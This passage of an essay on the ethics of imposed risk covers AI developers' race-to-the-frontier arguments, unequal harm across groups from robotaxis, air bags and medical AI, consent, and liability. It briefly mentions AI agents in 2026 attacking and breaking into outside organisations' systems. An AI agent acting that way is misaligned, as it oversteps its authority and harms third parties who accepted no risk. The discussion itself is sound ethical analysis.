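OpenAI adopted a similar clause in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. The clause lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. It must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

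The argument about rivals is sometimes correct. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 11% with three developers in the race, and would fall to 10% if one left and nothing else changed. If that developer's safety research lowers the risk by 2 points, losing the research would bring the risk to 12%, so the developer does less harm by staying. But this conclusion depends on the value of the developer's own research, which it has a strong incentive to overestimate.

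The argument also depends on what a company's models replace. If customers would otherwise use a more dangerous model, the company prevents some harm. If its products attract new users, or make its rivals work faster to catch up, they add exposure to risk, as robotaxis do when they create new trips.

Even if each company correctly estimates the risk it adds, the sum of those estimates can understate the risk the companies create together. In the example, each of three identical developers could say that it adds only 1 point of risk. Those estimates add up to 3 points, but together the developers create 11. Each would compare itself with a race that the other two continue, so none of their baselines includes the option of all three stopping, which would remove all 11 points.

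A baseline set by a competitor can also fall with every release if companies may weaken their safeguards whenever the competitor does. Under GAMAB, the French railway rule, the standard never falls. OpenAI's requirement to stay safer than the rival slows the decline but doesn't stop it, since a company can keep weakening its safeguards as long as it stays slightly safer than a competitor that is doing the same.

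Publishing the estimates would at least let outsiders check them. Anthropic has promised a Risk Report every three to six months, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that these reports will assess both the overall risk and the marginal risk, the part the company adds. A small marginal risk may be a good reason for one company to continue, but if the overall risk is high, it may be an equally good reason for governments to restrain all of them. Anthropic writes that the best solution is probably for third parties to decide, for all relevant developers, which safety arguments are adequate.

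Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had long argued for pressing ahead with AI development. Häggström criticises Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, from earlier in 2026, for listing many dangers while insisting that advancing AI capabilities was the only option. In September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slower progress. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed independent evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing, and Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right.

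The proposal addresses the weak point in the argument about rivals. A company can't justify going ahead by saying that others will do so anyway if those others agree to slow down too, and a joint slowdown becomes an option it has to include in its comparison. So far, however, Anthropic has committed unilaterally only to the evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would match that commitment. Evaluators can tell the public how dangerous a system is, but they don't slow its development unless somebody acts on their findings.

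## Who is harmed and who is spared

The calculations for robotaxis, cancer screening and superintelligence add together the harms to different people, which premise 3 says is legitimate. But the total can fall while some people's risk rises. Suppose human drivers in a region kill 100 people a year, 90 in group A and 10 in group B. After an automated system takes over the driving, 40 people in group A and 20 in group B die each year. Total deaths fall by 40 a year, but the risk for group B doubles.

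### Three rules

If only the total number of deaths matters, the region should release the system, since 60 deaths are fewer than 100, even if deaths in group B rose from 10 to 59.

A rule against making any group worse off forbids the release. Suppose developers could make the system more cautious around group B, so that 55 people in group A and 10 in group B die each year. The rule permits this version, although 5 more people die than with the original.

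One can also give priority to the people who are already most at risk. The verdict then depends on how many people belong to each group, which the death counts don't reveal. Here are two regions with the same deaths as before:

| | Number of people | Yearly deaths per 100,000 before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Region where cyclists lose** | | | |
| Group A: car occupants | 9 million | 1 | 0.4 |
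| Group B: cyclists | 100,000 | 10 | 20 |
| **Region where cyclists gain** | | | |
| Group A: cyclists | 500,000 | 18 | 8 |
| Group B: car occupants | 1 million | 1 | 2 |

If more cyclists die under the system, giving priority to those most at risk counts against it, because cyclists were already in ten times as much danger as car occupants. The same principle counts in the system's favour if fewer cyclists die and the extra deaths are among car occupants, who were safer to begin with.

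Priority for the worse off doesn't have to be absolute. Bostrom, for example, gives them extra weight. If a cyclist's death counts *w* times as much as a car occupant's, the system still reduces weighted harm in the region where more cyclists die as long as 10*w* is less than 50, so someone would have to count a cyclist's death more than five times as heavily to reject it.

The rules conflict less often than the example suggests. If the region could keep human drivers wherever group B is at risk and use the system everywhere else, 40 people in group A and 10 in group B would die. That is the lowest total so far, and no group is worse off. So even for someone who only counts deaths, a system that endangers an identifiable group is often not the best choice. The hard cases are those where nobody can separate the groups, as when cyclists and cars share a street.

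### Pedestrians and schoolchildren

In the best-known driving example, from Goodall's *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles* (2021), automated vehicles kill 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. Goodall thought such vehicles might be unacceptable even though they save 900 lives overall. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) credits the philosopher Patrick Lin with a similar point about cyclists, and uses it to answer people who say that research on the ethics of these vehicles causes deaths by delaying them.

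A rule that minimises total deaths favours Goodall's vehicle. So does a rule that gives priority to pedestrians, unless it counts a pedestrian's death more than ten times as much as an occupant's. Only a rule that no group may end up worse off clearly forbids the vehicle. But most people are pedestrians on some trips and car occupants on others, and someone who drives every day and seldom walks far would probably be safer overall. Children and adults who don't travel by car have the strongest objection, because they would face the added danger and get little in return.

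Koopman and Widen imagine a more extreme case, in which automated vehicles cut road deaths in half but every remaining victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. At current US death rates, that would be about 18,000 children a year. They acknowledge that this exact pattern is unlikely, but the case exposes a gap in the priority rule. Children at school buses are fairly safe today, so they wouldn't count as "already most at risk". A sensible version of the rule also has to consider who would be most at risk after the change.

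The case is disturbing partly because such a narrow pattern looks like a fixable defect. Koopman and Widen expect people to object to systematic losses that a design change could prevent at reasonable cost, even if total harm has fallen. This objection concerns premise 5 as much as premise 3, because a repaired car would be better than both the faulty one and the human driver.

Waymo's cars have repeatedly passed stopped school buses illegally, though they did not hit a child in any of the cases below. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded 23 cases and Atlanta's had recorded nine. The violations in Austin continued after the software update in Waymo's December 2025 recall. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA later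 began to examine whether the update had worked. Waymo said it had received no citations since March 2026.

In Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026), Waymo says it is confident that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. That may be true, but the school districts' counts can't confirm it because they don't give a rate per encounter with a bus, for Waymos or for human drivers. Human drivers also pass stopped buses, and remote staff can wrongly clear a Waymo to do so. According to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), a Waymo in Austin stopped for a bus in January and asked a remote worker whether the bus's signals were active. The worker wrongly said no, the Waymo drove on, and five other vehicles passed the bus too.

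Both districts asked Waymo to stop carrying passengers at the times when children travel to and from school. Separating the cars from children in this way can satisfy two rules at once, but only if the human drivers who replace the Waymos are safer for children at those times. On 23 January, a Waymo hit a girl who had run into the road near her school in Santa Monica, California, and she suffered minor injuries. Waymo said its car had braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her, and that, according to its model, an attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. If the model is right, keeping Waymos away from schools would protect children from the cars' fault but expose them to harder impacts from human drivers, so it would be better to fix the fault.

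### The European recommendations

*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), a report by an expert group appointed by the European Commission, requires a positive, or at least neutral, risk balance. Its first recommendation adds that no category of road user, such as pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, should be at greater risk than with conventional driving. Less congestion or pollution cannot make up for more injuries. The rule applies separately to every new model and software update, so a company can't use the good record of its older cars to offset a dangerous new one.

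Their fifth recommendation gives some priority to road users who suffer a disproportionate share of the harm. Researchers should compare each type of road user's share of the harm with its share of the time people spend on the road. If cyclists suffer far more than their share, regulators may require automated cars to slow down near them or give them more room. The group says this would not value cyclists' lives more highly, because the aim is to correct an inequality that partly results from how people drive. The protection must not raise harm to other road users above its present level.

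Bonnefon and colleagues therefore combine two of the three rules and allow priority only where nobody else ends up worse off than today. The system fails this combined rule in the region where cyclists are worse off. It also fails in the region where they are better off, because ten more car occupants die there.

A rule about groups needs a list of them. Koopman and Widen suggest road workers, children, old people, people with disabilities and people with darker skin, among others. The list can't grow indefinitely, because if the groups are small enough, some group will always do worse. Checking more groups also makes false alarms more likely. If a regulator checks 20 groups, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will appear worse off when none is. It makes sense to choose the groups in advance, based on who is easily hurt, hard for sensors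 to detect or unlikely to benefit.

### Can automated cars meet the rule?

Waymo's data suggest that a fleet can satisfy the European rule for the main categories of road user. Up to June 2026, its cars had these injury crashes with people outside cars:

| Other road user | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
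| Cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74% to 94% |
| Motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 82% | 63% to 92% |

The intervals don't include the uncertainty in the human figures. Waymo's other injury crashes, mostly between cars, fell by about 81%. Pedestrians and cyclists therefore appear to have gained at least as much as people in cars, the opposite of Goodall's example.

Without Waymo's correction for unreported crashes, the reductions would be about 89% for pedestrians, 80% for cyclists and 73% for motorcyclists, so the correction doesn't change the conclusion. Quartz (2026) mentions analysts' concern that the cars stay on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. This is a more serious limit, because the figures provide little evidence about the risk to cyclists on dark country roads.

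Waymo's results can't rule out harm to a smaller group either. Waymo doesn't break them down by age or disability, and seven pedestrian crashes would be too few to divide further. Risk can also differ between neighbourhoods. In 2024, *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* noted that 11 of the 74 robotaxi incidents reported by San Francisco's fire department happened near the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. The fire department is unusually busy there, so the figure may reflect the number of emergencies as well as the robotaxis' behaviour. No one had shown that these incidents injured anybody, but delaying a fire engine puts the people waiting for it at risk.

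It is much harder to show that each software update meets the rule. In 10 million miles, average human drivers would have about 3.4 injury crashes with pedestrians and 1.6 with motorcyclists. An update that was as dangerous to motorcyclists as human drivers are would have a 20% chance of no injury crashes with them over that distance. Bonnefon and colleagues therefore also want data on near misses and on particular functions, such as how reliably a car recognises traffic lights.

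Designers can also shift risk between road users deliberately. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, simulated 683 traffic scenarios with a car that minimised only its own risk and with one that balanced its risk against everyone else's. The balancing car took on 7.5% to 8.7% more risk, while the other road users each faced 8.4% to 22.3% less. A car that accounted only for the risk to other road users did worst overall, because it put itself in too much danger.

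These figures are risk estimates from a simulation in which other vehicles didn't react to the car, but they suggest that protecting people outside the car may add fairly little to its passengers' risk. If a passenger's risk in an automated car were 20% of the risk with a human driver, an 8.7% increase would raise it to about 22%, so the passenger would still be far safer in the automated car.

### Air bags in the 1990s

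When air bags became common, American regulators had to deal with the fact that they shifted risk from some people to others. In *Air Bags and On-Off Switches* (1997), NHTSA estimated that air bags had saved about 2,620 people by 1 November 1997. By the same date, its investigators had confirmed that air bags had killed 87 people, 49 of them children, often in mild crashes. Many of the children were not wearing seat belts or were babies in rear-facing seats, directly in front of the air bag. Small adults who sat close to the steering wheel were also in danger.

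Air bags saved about 30 people for every person they killed, but they appeared to kill more children in the front seat than they saved. In a 1997 JAMA paper, Braver and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety estimated that passenger air bags raised the risk of death in frontal crashes by 34% for children under ten, but lowered it for front-seat passengers as a whole.

One cause was the safety test, which required air bags to protect an unbelted dummy the size of an average man in a 30 mph crash into a barrier. To pass, air bags had to inflate with great force. In 1997, NHTSA changed the test so that manufacturers could make air bags less powerful, and it allowed people at special risk to have off switches fitted. It also urged parents to put children in the back seat. A rule from 2000 required new air bags that would either stay off or inflate gently when a child was in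 front. Manufacturers had to test these air bags with dummies representing a baby, a three-year-old, a six-year-old and a small woman, and began phasing the air bags in from 2003.

Deaths caused by air bags fell sharply. NHTSA counted more than 290 from 1990 to 2008, nearly 90% of them in vehicles built before 1998. Its later evaluation of the redesign found a much lower risk for children and no clear loss of protection for adults. Most of the trade-off between adults and children had come from the design, and regulators learned this only because they looked at the victims separately.

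The case also shows a drawback of the rule that no group may end up worse off. If NHTSA had banned air bags until they were safe for children, many adults would have died in the meantime. It could have banned only passenger air bags, since those had killed the children and most of the people saved were drivers. Instead, it kept both and reduced the danger step by step. This was defensible for adults, but less so for the children who died before the warnings and new designs arrived.

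### Adding up different lives

Utilitarians think that every death counts equally and that how deaths are distributed matters only through further effects, such as fear or lost trust. They can point to the more cautious system from the start of the section, which protects group B but leads to five more deaths a year. Those five people could reasonably ask why their deaths matter less. In the 1950s, the economist John Harsanyi proposed choosing as if one had an equal chance of being anybody in society. Someone choosing this way would prefer the system with 60 deaths to the one with 65, because it gives them a better chance of survival.

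John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarianism treats society like a single person. One person can accept a painful operation now in return for better health later. But when one group's risk doubles so that another's can fall, the people who face the added risk are not the ones who benefit.

Contractualists take this objection further. They ask whether one could justify a policy to each person separately, and compare individual complaints without adding them together. T. M. Scanlon set out the best-known version of this view in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Contractualists disagree about whether to judge the complaints before an event, when people face only risks, or afterwards, when some have died.

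In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), Johann Frick defends judging people's complaints about a risk by their prospects beforehand. He imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they receive one of two vaccines. One saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The other gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 will die. Before anyone knows who these children are, the riskier vaccine is the better choice for every child. Afterwards, the 1,000 have a far stronger complaint than anyone could make about the safer vaccine, because they died so that others could avoid a paralysed leg. Frick thinks we may choose the riskier one, as most people would.

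We can judge the regional examples beforehand by comparing how much each person's yearly risk changes. In the example where cyclists lose, each cyclist's risk rises by 10 in 100,000, while each car occupant's falls by less than 1 in 100,000. The cyclists have a much stronger complaint, so the system is unjustified even though it saves 40 lives. In the example where cyclists gain, each cyclist's risk falls by 10 in 100,000 and each car occupant's rises by 1 in 100,000, so the system is justified. This seems more sensible than permitting both systems because total deaths fall, or forbidding both because one group does worse.

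If complaints are judged after the outcome is known, and 60 people die with the system but 100 die without it, every victim has the same complaint. A strict refusal to add complaints together then leaves no way to choose. Scanlon let numbers break such ties, which again favors the option with fewer deaths. The approach gives a stronger objection to induced use, where someone may die because other people took extra trips for convenience. But applied strictly, it would forbid nearly all motor traffic.

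Many of the victims are likely to be people who would not have died under human driving. Deaths in group B rise by 10, so at least 10 of the 60 people the system kills would otherwise have lived, and possibly all 60 would have. If a victim's own risk had fallen, the system was at least a good bet for them, as the riskier vaccine was for each child. It was a bad bet from the start for someone whose risk had doubled, and compensating the family doesn't change that.

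Improving everyone's prospects in advance isn't always enough to justify a policy. Frick considers a lottery that selects people for deadly medical experiments. The resulting cures might improve everyone's chances of survival, but forcing the selected people to take part would still be wrong. He therefore requires that a policy be justifiable to each person at every stage of carrying it out. By this test, a carmaker that discovers its cars often fail to detect wheelchair users can't defend keeping those cars on the road by citing everyone's low risk at launch, because it now knows whom the cars endanger.

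### A good average in medicine

Medical AI can be accurate on average and still fail particular groups of patients. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025), Yang and colleagues used five image collections from different parts of the world to test AI models that detect disease in chest X-rays about as well as specialists. Compared with radiologists, the models more often missed disease in women and Black patients, and the gap was even larger for Black women. The study did not measure whether the missed diagnoses led to injuries.

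A lower average error rate can hide harm to a smaller group. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients with a serious disease, 900 from a majority group and 100 from a minority. Doctors miss 10% of cases in both groups, or 100 in all. An AI system misses 7% in the majority and 15% in the minority, or 63 and 15 cases. The total falls from 100 to 78, but missed cases in the minority rise from 10 to 15.

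The hospital could use the AI for the majority and keep doctors for the minority, which would bring the total down to 73. But sorting patients by race is objectionable in itself and would give one group slower service. The hospital could instead have a doctor read every X-ray the AI labels normal, or ask the developer to fix the model. It would only know to do this, though, if somebody had measured the results for each group.

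### Is the present distribution any fairer?

Defenders of automation can reply that human driving also distributes harm unfairly. Drivers often kill pedestrians and cyclists, who seldom kill people in cars. Nobody chose this distribution because it was just, so it seems odd to make it the standard for every new system.

This is a good reply when the new system helps the people who were worst off. In the region where cyclists gain, the rule that no group may end up worse off would block a change that saves 50 cyclists but kills ten more car occupants. Bonnefon and colleagues would block it too, despite their concern for cyclists. If no version of the system could avoid the ten deaths, blocking the change would be hard to defend, since the occupants would still face only a quarter of the cyclists' risk.

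The unfairness of human driving doesn't justify a system that adds to the danger for people who were already at greater risk. If cyclists are worse off, their complaint is stronger because the system adds to a disadvantage they already had. Nor does that unfairness justify endangering a group that human drivers treat fairly well. Children are comparatively safe at school buses partly because the law makes traffic stop for them. That protection is deliberate, and a company doesn't earn the right to weaken it by making other people safer.

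## Consent, fault and compensation

A pedestrian may be safer since robotaxis arrived in her city and still object that nobody asked for her consent. She bears an imposed risk, meaning one she did not choose. If a robotaxi hits her, someone still has to pay for her treatment, even though deaths in the city have fallen.

### Who chooses the risk

People who order a robotaxi know that no human is driving, and they could take a bus instead. Valid consent in medicine also requires the patient to understand the main risks and the alternatives. Someone who lets an AI renew her prescription would need to know roughly how often it renews the wrong drug. When Utah's pilot began, nobody could have told her how often that happens when no doctor approves the renewal. Consent also means less when there is no alternative. A patient with no doctor nearby may accept an AI because it is all she can get, and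 she may be right to, but her choice doesn't show that she thinks it is safe enough.

Passengers can accept a risk for themselves, but not for the pedestrian in front of the car. Similarly, a company that gives an AI agent access to its own database accepts the risk of losing data, but the outside organisations that agents attacked in 2026 had not accepted any risk.

*Imposed Risk Controversies*, an analysis from 1982, rejects the idea that people tacitly agree to a technology by living where it is introduced, since they never made a deliberate choice to accept it. By this reasoning, residents of a city have not agreed to robotaxis that arrived after they did. The case for tacit agreement is stronger for newcomers. People who move to San Francisco today know about the cars, which someone who bought a flat there in 2010 could not have foreseen.

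Nobody could avoid the danger from a superintelligence by moving away. If 99.99% of the world's 8.2 billion people agreed to launch one, 820,000 would still have refused. More than two billion people are children, who can't give valid consent.

### Why a net benefit may not be enough

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) argues in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, though other considerations can override it. He imagines a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who has a 90% chance of dying in an explosion just after he finishes the job, or release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. Sending the repairman leads to 0.9 expected deaths and releasing the gas to 10, yet Hansson thinks a rational manager could refuse to send him, because sending him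 would be unfair and infringe his rights.

Ten expected deaths are a lot to accept for the sake of that refusal. But most people would feel differently about the case if the repairman volunteered. His consent wouldn't change any of the probabilities, so a comparison of expected deaths would leave it out.

Hansson mainly objects to the rule that a risk is acceptable whenever its total benefits outweigh it. That rule would allow a factory to endanger its neighbours for the profit of people who live elsewhere. A positive risk balance is less open to this objection because it compares harm with harm. If robotaxis replace human drivers and a pedestrian's own risk drops by 80%, the company has exposed her to a new kind of danger but has made her safer overall. She has a much stronger complaint if her own risk rises, or if the system creates a danger that nobody caused before.

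### If everyone had a veto

Requiring people's consent is the simplest way to respect their right not to be put at risk, but as Hansson points out, it would let any resident forbid everyone else to drive in her town, and let them forbid her to heat her house with coal. Even if only one resident in 10,000 objected to cars, a town of 100,000 people would almost certainly have several objectors. Their veto would stop human drivers as well as automated ones, so it can't be a reason to prefer either.

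Madeleine Hayenhjelm and Jonathan Wolff call this the problem of paralysis in their survey *The Moral Problem of Risk Imposition* (2012). The obvious alternative, adding up costs and benefits, ignores how they are distributed. Some philosophers turn to contractualism instead, but Hayenhjelm and Wolff find it hard to say exactly what such a theory would require, especially for new risks that affect huge numbers of people, such as climate change. General AI would be another such risk.

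The right not to be put at risk could lapse when the risk is very small. Hansson reports that the usual proposals for a negligible risk of death are one in 100,000 and one in a million. The result depends on whether the limit applies to a single trip or to a lifetime of driving. A 10-mile drive in the United States has about a one in 9 million chance of ending in a death, so either limit would allow it. But at current rates an American has roughly a 1 in 120 chance of dying on the road over a lifetime, and an 80% reduction would still leave a 1 in 600 chance, so a lifetime limit would forbid both human and automated driving. Hansson also discusses Robert Nozick's older objection that a theory on which stealing a penny violates someone's rights gives no principled way to decide which probabilities are too small to matter.

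### What people would agree to

Instead of asking everyone for consent, one can ask what reasonable people would agree to. Hansson objects that reasonable people follow different rules when they face risk. Some maximise the average outcome, while others try to avoid the worst one. If we assume they all follow the same rule, that rule already determines what they would accept, so imagining their agreement adds nothing.

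Appeals to hypothetical consent face a serious problem with general AI, because cautious people may refuse Bostrom's gamble even if it raises their life expectancy. The problem matters much less for a robotaxi that lowers everyone's chance of dying in a crash, because a smaller chance of the same harm is better under almost any sensible decision rule. The appeal to hypothetical consent is therefore strongest when everyone's own risk falls, but in that case it adds little to the comparison of risks.

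Hansson's own criterion, which he had also defended in 2003, is based on exchange. If every risk had to benefit the person exposed to it, all traffic would have to stop, because a resident of Stockholm gains nothing from a particular stranger's driving. But she does gain from an arrangement that lets strangers endanger her by driving and lets her do the same to them. The risks don't have to be of the same kind. She might live near a factory whose product she never uses, while somebody else lives near the factory that makes what she buys.

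If mutual advantage were the only requirement, it would be acceptable for a lower class to do all the dangerous work and be only slightly better off than it would be outside society. Hansson therefore also requires fairness, so that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only as "part of an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage".

A robotaxi service meets this criterion fairly easily for pedestrians if it makes them safer and they can use it. If the service doubles the risk for cyclists, it fails unless they get a fair share of some other advantage. An AI agent that breaks into an outside company's systems fails because the company gets nothing in return. A superintelligence could meet the criterion only if people had good reason to expect a fair share of its benefits, and a developer's promise would be weak evidence that they would get one.

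Hansson calls the criterion preliminary, and it doesn't settle which baseline to use or how large a system to consider when judging whether someone benefits. The baseline could be today's traffic or no traffic at all. If a company could claim that its cars are part of a modern economy that benefits pedestrians, almost any risk would pass. Even so, the criterion requires the company to explain why it may expose a particular person to the risk, not just show that the overall balance of risk is favourable.

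A more practical solution is to let elected bodies decide. Parliament can license automated cars as it licenses human drivers, and pedestrians have as many votes as passengers. People who voted against the law face the risk without having individually consented, but they have a say and a way to reverse the decision. This justification is less convincing when officials decide without a public debate, as in Utah, where the medical licensing board learned of the prescription pilot only afterwards. A national parliament also doesn't represent foreigners. If Congress approved a superintelligence, about 96% of the people the system might kill would have had no say, because Americans are only about 4% of the world's population.

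### A model of collective consent

A majority can approve something that is terrible for a minority. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) examines how a group could consent to some options and rule out others without giving everyone a veto. In its model, each person says how much they like each option and which ones they find acceptable. Any number of options may pass, including none.

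The model has three grounds for rejecting an option. The first is that too few people accept it, though the threshold depends on the decision. The second is that it harms a minority disproportionately, so any group should be able to block some share of the options, with larger groups able to block a larger share. The third is that another option is decisively better. For example, if everyone accepts one option, no option that somebody rejects should pass.

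The researchers favour a version in which objectors can block an option if none of them finds it acceptable and

objectors ÷ approvers > 1 − share of options that all the objectors prefer

Suppose 100 people consider ten plans for robotaxis, and 60 accept a certain plan while 40 don't. The plan would pass by simple majority. The veto rule instead compares the ratio of objectors to approvers, 40/60 or about 0.67, with one minus the share of the ten plans that all the objectors prefer to this one. If they all prefer the same four plans, the second number is 0.6, and they can block the plan because 0.67 is higher. If they agree on only three better plans, it is 0.7 and they can't. When objectors outnumber approvers, they can always block the plan. A further step removes options that lose to clearly better ones.

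Dong and colleagues tested several rules on five datasets. In one, people had ranked four AI answers to ethical questions and could mark answers as unacceptable. In 50 of 319 cases, a majority rule passed at least one answer that a minority should have been able to block. In 52 cases, a veto rule without a majority requirement passed answers that fewer than half of the people accepted. Another dataset used preferences that researchers had inferred from people's choices in driving dilemmas. The researchers also generated its approvals, so nobody had consented to a driving policy.

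The model assumes that people answer honestly, and its result depends on who writes the list of options. If a company adds ten plans that the 40 objectors like even less than the original plan, the four plans they prefer make up only a fifth of the list, and the objectors can no longer block the original plan.

Small groups get little protection even when they face the greatest danger. In the region described in the previous section, the system doubles the risk to cyclists, who are 100,000 of the 9.1 million people there. If everyone else approves the system, the cyclists can block it only if they prefer more than about 98.9% of the options to it, which is impossible when there are ten options. Giving more weight to people who face more risk would help the cyclists, but somebody would have to choose the weights.

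### Nobody consented to human drivers

Defenders of automation can reply that pedestrians never agreed to human drivers either, and that patients don't choose tired doctors. If people may impose those risks without consent, it seems unfair to require consent only for the safer machine.

Hansson's idea of exchange points to a real but fairly small difference between human drivers and robotaxis. People who drive accept danger from other drivers in return for permission to endanger them. A pedestrian has no similar exchange with a robotaxi company, because she will never run a fleet of her own. The difference is small because human drivers also endanger many people who don't drive. Those people benefit from traffic in other ways, such as deliveries and ambulances, and a robotaxi may offer a blind person more than human traffic ever did. The difference matters little when the pedestrian's own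 risk falls.

The tired doctor is a weaker example. Patients consent to treatment, but they seldom know how long their doctor has been awake, and many would object if they did. This is a reason to limit doctors' hours and tell patients more. It doesn't show that a hospital may use an AI on patients without telling them. A hospital can easily tell patients about the AI and offer a doctor to those who refuse it.

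The reply that people already live with the same kind of imposed risk fails for general AI. A developer who launched a superintelligence would be imposing a risk on people, whereas nobody imposes old age on them, even though they never consented to it. The people exposed to the superintelligence might still gain on average.

### A good record is no defence

Someone who accepts automated cars in general may still have a claim against the company whose car injures them. Negligence depends on whether a person took reasonable care in the case at hand, so a good average safety record doesn't settle the matter. Koopman and Widen give the example of a driver with a perfect 40-year record who runs a red light while drunk and causes a crash. The record may lead to a milder sentence, but the driver is still guilty. They add that saving 1,000 lives would not excuse a homicide either.

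Koopman and Widen imagine an automated car that runs a red light and kills a pedestrian in a crosswalk while its owner sleeps in a reclining seat. A human driver who did this without an excuse would normally be negligent simply for breaking the traffic law. US law has not settled who is responsible when a computer is driving. Koopman and Widen want the law to hold the computer to the same standard as a human driver and to hold the manufacturer responsible when the computer falls short, even if the manufacturer's cars have halved the death rate.

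The German ethics commission preferred to rely on product liability, the law on defective products. Koopman and Widen would keep product liability but also allow ordinary negligence claims, which they consider cheaper and more efficient in everyday accidents. In the red-light case, the victim's family has to show that the light was red to prove negligence, but may need experts to examine the software to prove a defect. The manufacturer's safety record could also matter more in a product liability case, because courts often weigh a design's benefits against its risks.

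A good average safety record is an especially poor excuse for deliberately breaking a safety rule. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* describes a US recall of a driving system that its makers had programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. A company that thinks a traffic law is too strict can ask for it to be changed, but crashing less often than human drivers doesn't entitle the company to exempt its own cars.

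A fault-based system can also leave victims with nothing. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that turned across the path of a speeding car, then stopped in its lane, and the two collided. If the speeding driver lost $100,000 and a court found him 60% at fault, some US states would award him $40,000. Others award nothing to a claimant who is at least half at fault, and a few award nothing to a claimant with any fault.

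### When one company pays

Liability for human driving is spread over millions of drivers and their insurers, but a company that runs an automated fleet bears all of its fleet's liability. At the 2025 death rate, human drivers would kill about 18,000 people over half of America's yearly mileage. If one company drove those miles with an 80% lower death rate, about 3,600 people would still die. At $5 million per death, the company would owe $18 billion a year, which is only about 1 cent per mile.

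A self-driving car company could pay far more compensation than the drivers it replaces, even if its cars kill fewer people. Many US states require drivers to insure for only $25,000 to $50,000 per injured person, and few drivers can pay much more themselves. If human drivers cause 100 deaths and their insurers pay $50,000 for each, they pay $5 million in total. If the company's cars cause 20 deaths and it pays $5 million for each, it owes $100 million, which is 20 times as much for 80% fewer deaths. This could keep a safer system off the road, but the main reason for the difference is that the victims of human drivers receive too little.

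Concentrated liability also has an advantage, because a company that pays for every crash has a strong reason to find the fault and correct it across its whole fleet. A single driver's crash has little effect on how others drive. But the company also has the sensor data and the lawyers, which makes it a difficult opponent for an injured pedestrian.

In Britain, *Automated vehicles*, the first part of the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, makes the insurer liable if an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself and someone suffers damage. The victim doesn't have to prove that anybody was careless or that the software was defective. The law firm HSF Kramer's guide *Green light for new Automated and Electric Vehicles Act* (2018) explains that the human in the car can also claim, and that the insurer can recover the money from anyone else who was liable, such as the manufacturer.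 The insurer pays less if the victim was partly to blame.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals mainly with offences and regulation. The person in the driving seat is not criminally liable for how the vehicle drives itself, but stays responsible for matters such as insurance. Before the government authorises a vehicle, a company must take responsibility for how it drives. The regulator can fine the company, order it to put things right or withdraw the authorisation. The company commits a crime if it hides important safety information, but the Act does not make it guilty of careless driving. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface, therefore overstates the company's liability in describing manufacturers or developers as directly liable for driving offences.

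### Paying the people who are injured

The British insurer pays even if nobody did anything wrong, and philosophers disagree about why a victim should be entitled to that compensation. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and loses an arm when debris falls from a plane. He is one of ten million people who live under flight paths and don't benefit from air travel, each with a one in a million chance of such an injury. For $5 million, an airline fund could pay either $500,000 to each of the ten people expected to be injured or 50 cents in advance to each of the ten million.

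If we judge the risk only by people's prospects beforehand, as Frick does, the two schemes are equally good for Jeb, and $1 in advance would be better than either. Endörfer thinks it would be callous to tell Jeb after the accident that he has already had his dollar. People who dislike risk would prefer the larger payment after an injury, but Endörfer replies that they too would prefer a large enough sum in advance, and Jeb would still get nothing more for his arm. He concludes that we should judge the risk by how it is likely to turn out for the people it injures. On this view, a useful but dangerous activity can be acceptable if the people it injures receive enough to make up for the harm.

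The requirement to compensate each victim is convincing for injuries. A robotaxi company that injures a cyclist still owes the cyclist compensation, even if it makes streets safer or rides cheaper for everyone. The requirement is much harder to apply to deaths, because no payment can leave a dead person as well off as before.

### Vaccines as a model

Vaccination is the usual model for compensation without fault. In the 1980s, lawsuits drove several manufacturers out of the American market, and in 1986 Congress created a fund to compensate people injured by vaccines. Its money comes from a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents, so a dose of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is taxed $2.25.

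Claimants normally qualify if a listed injury began within a set time after a listed vaccine, unless the government shows that something else caused it. For other injuries, they must prove that the vaccine was the cause. The effects must usually last more than six months, unless the person died or needed surgery in hospital. The fund covers medical care and lost earnings, but the 1986 law capped the payment for pain and suffering at $250,000 and set the same amount for a death. Claimants must apply to the fund before suing the manufacturer.

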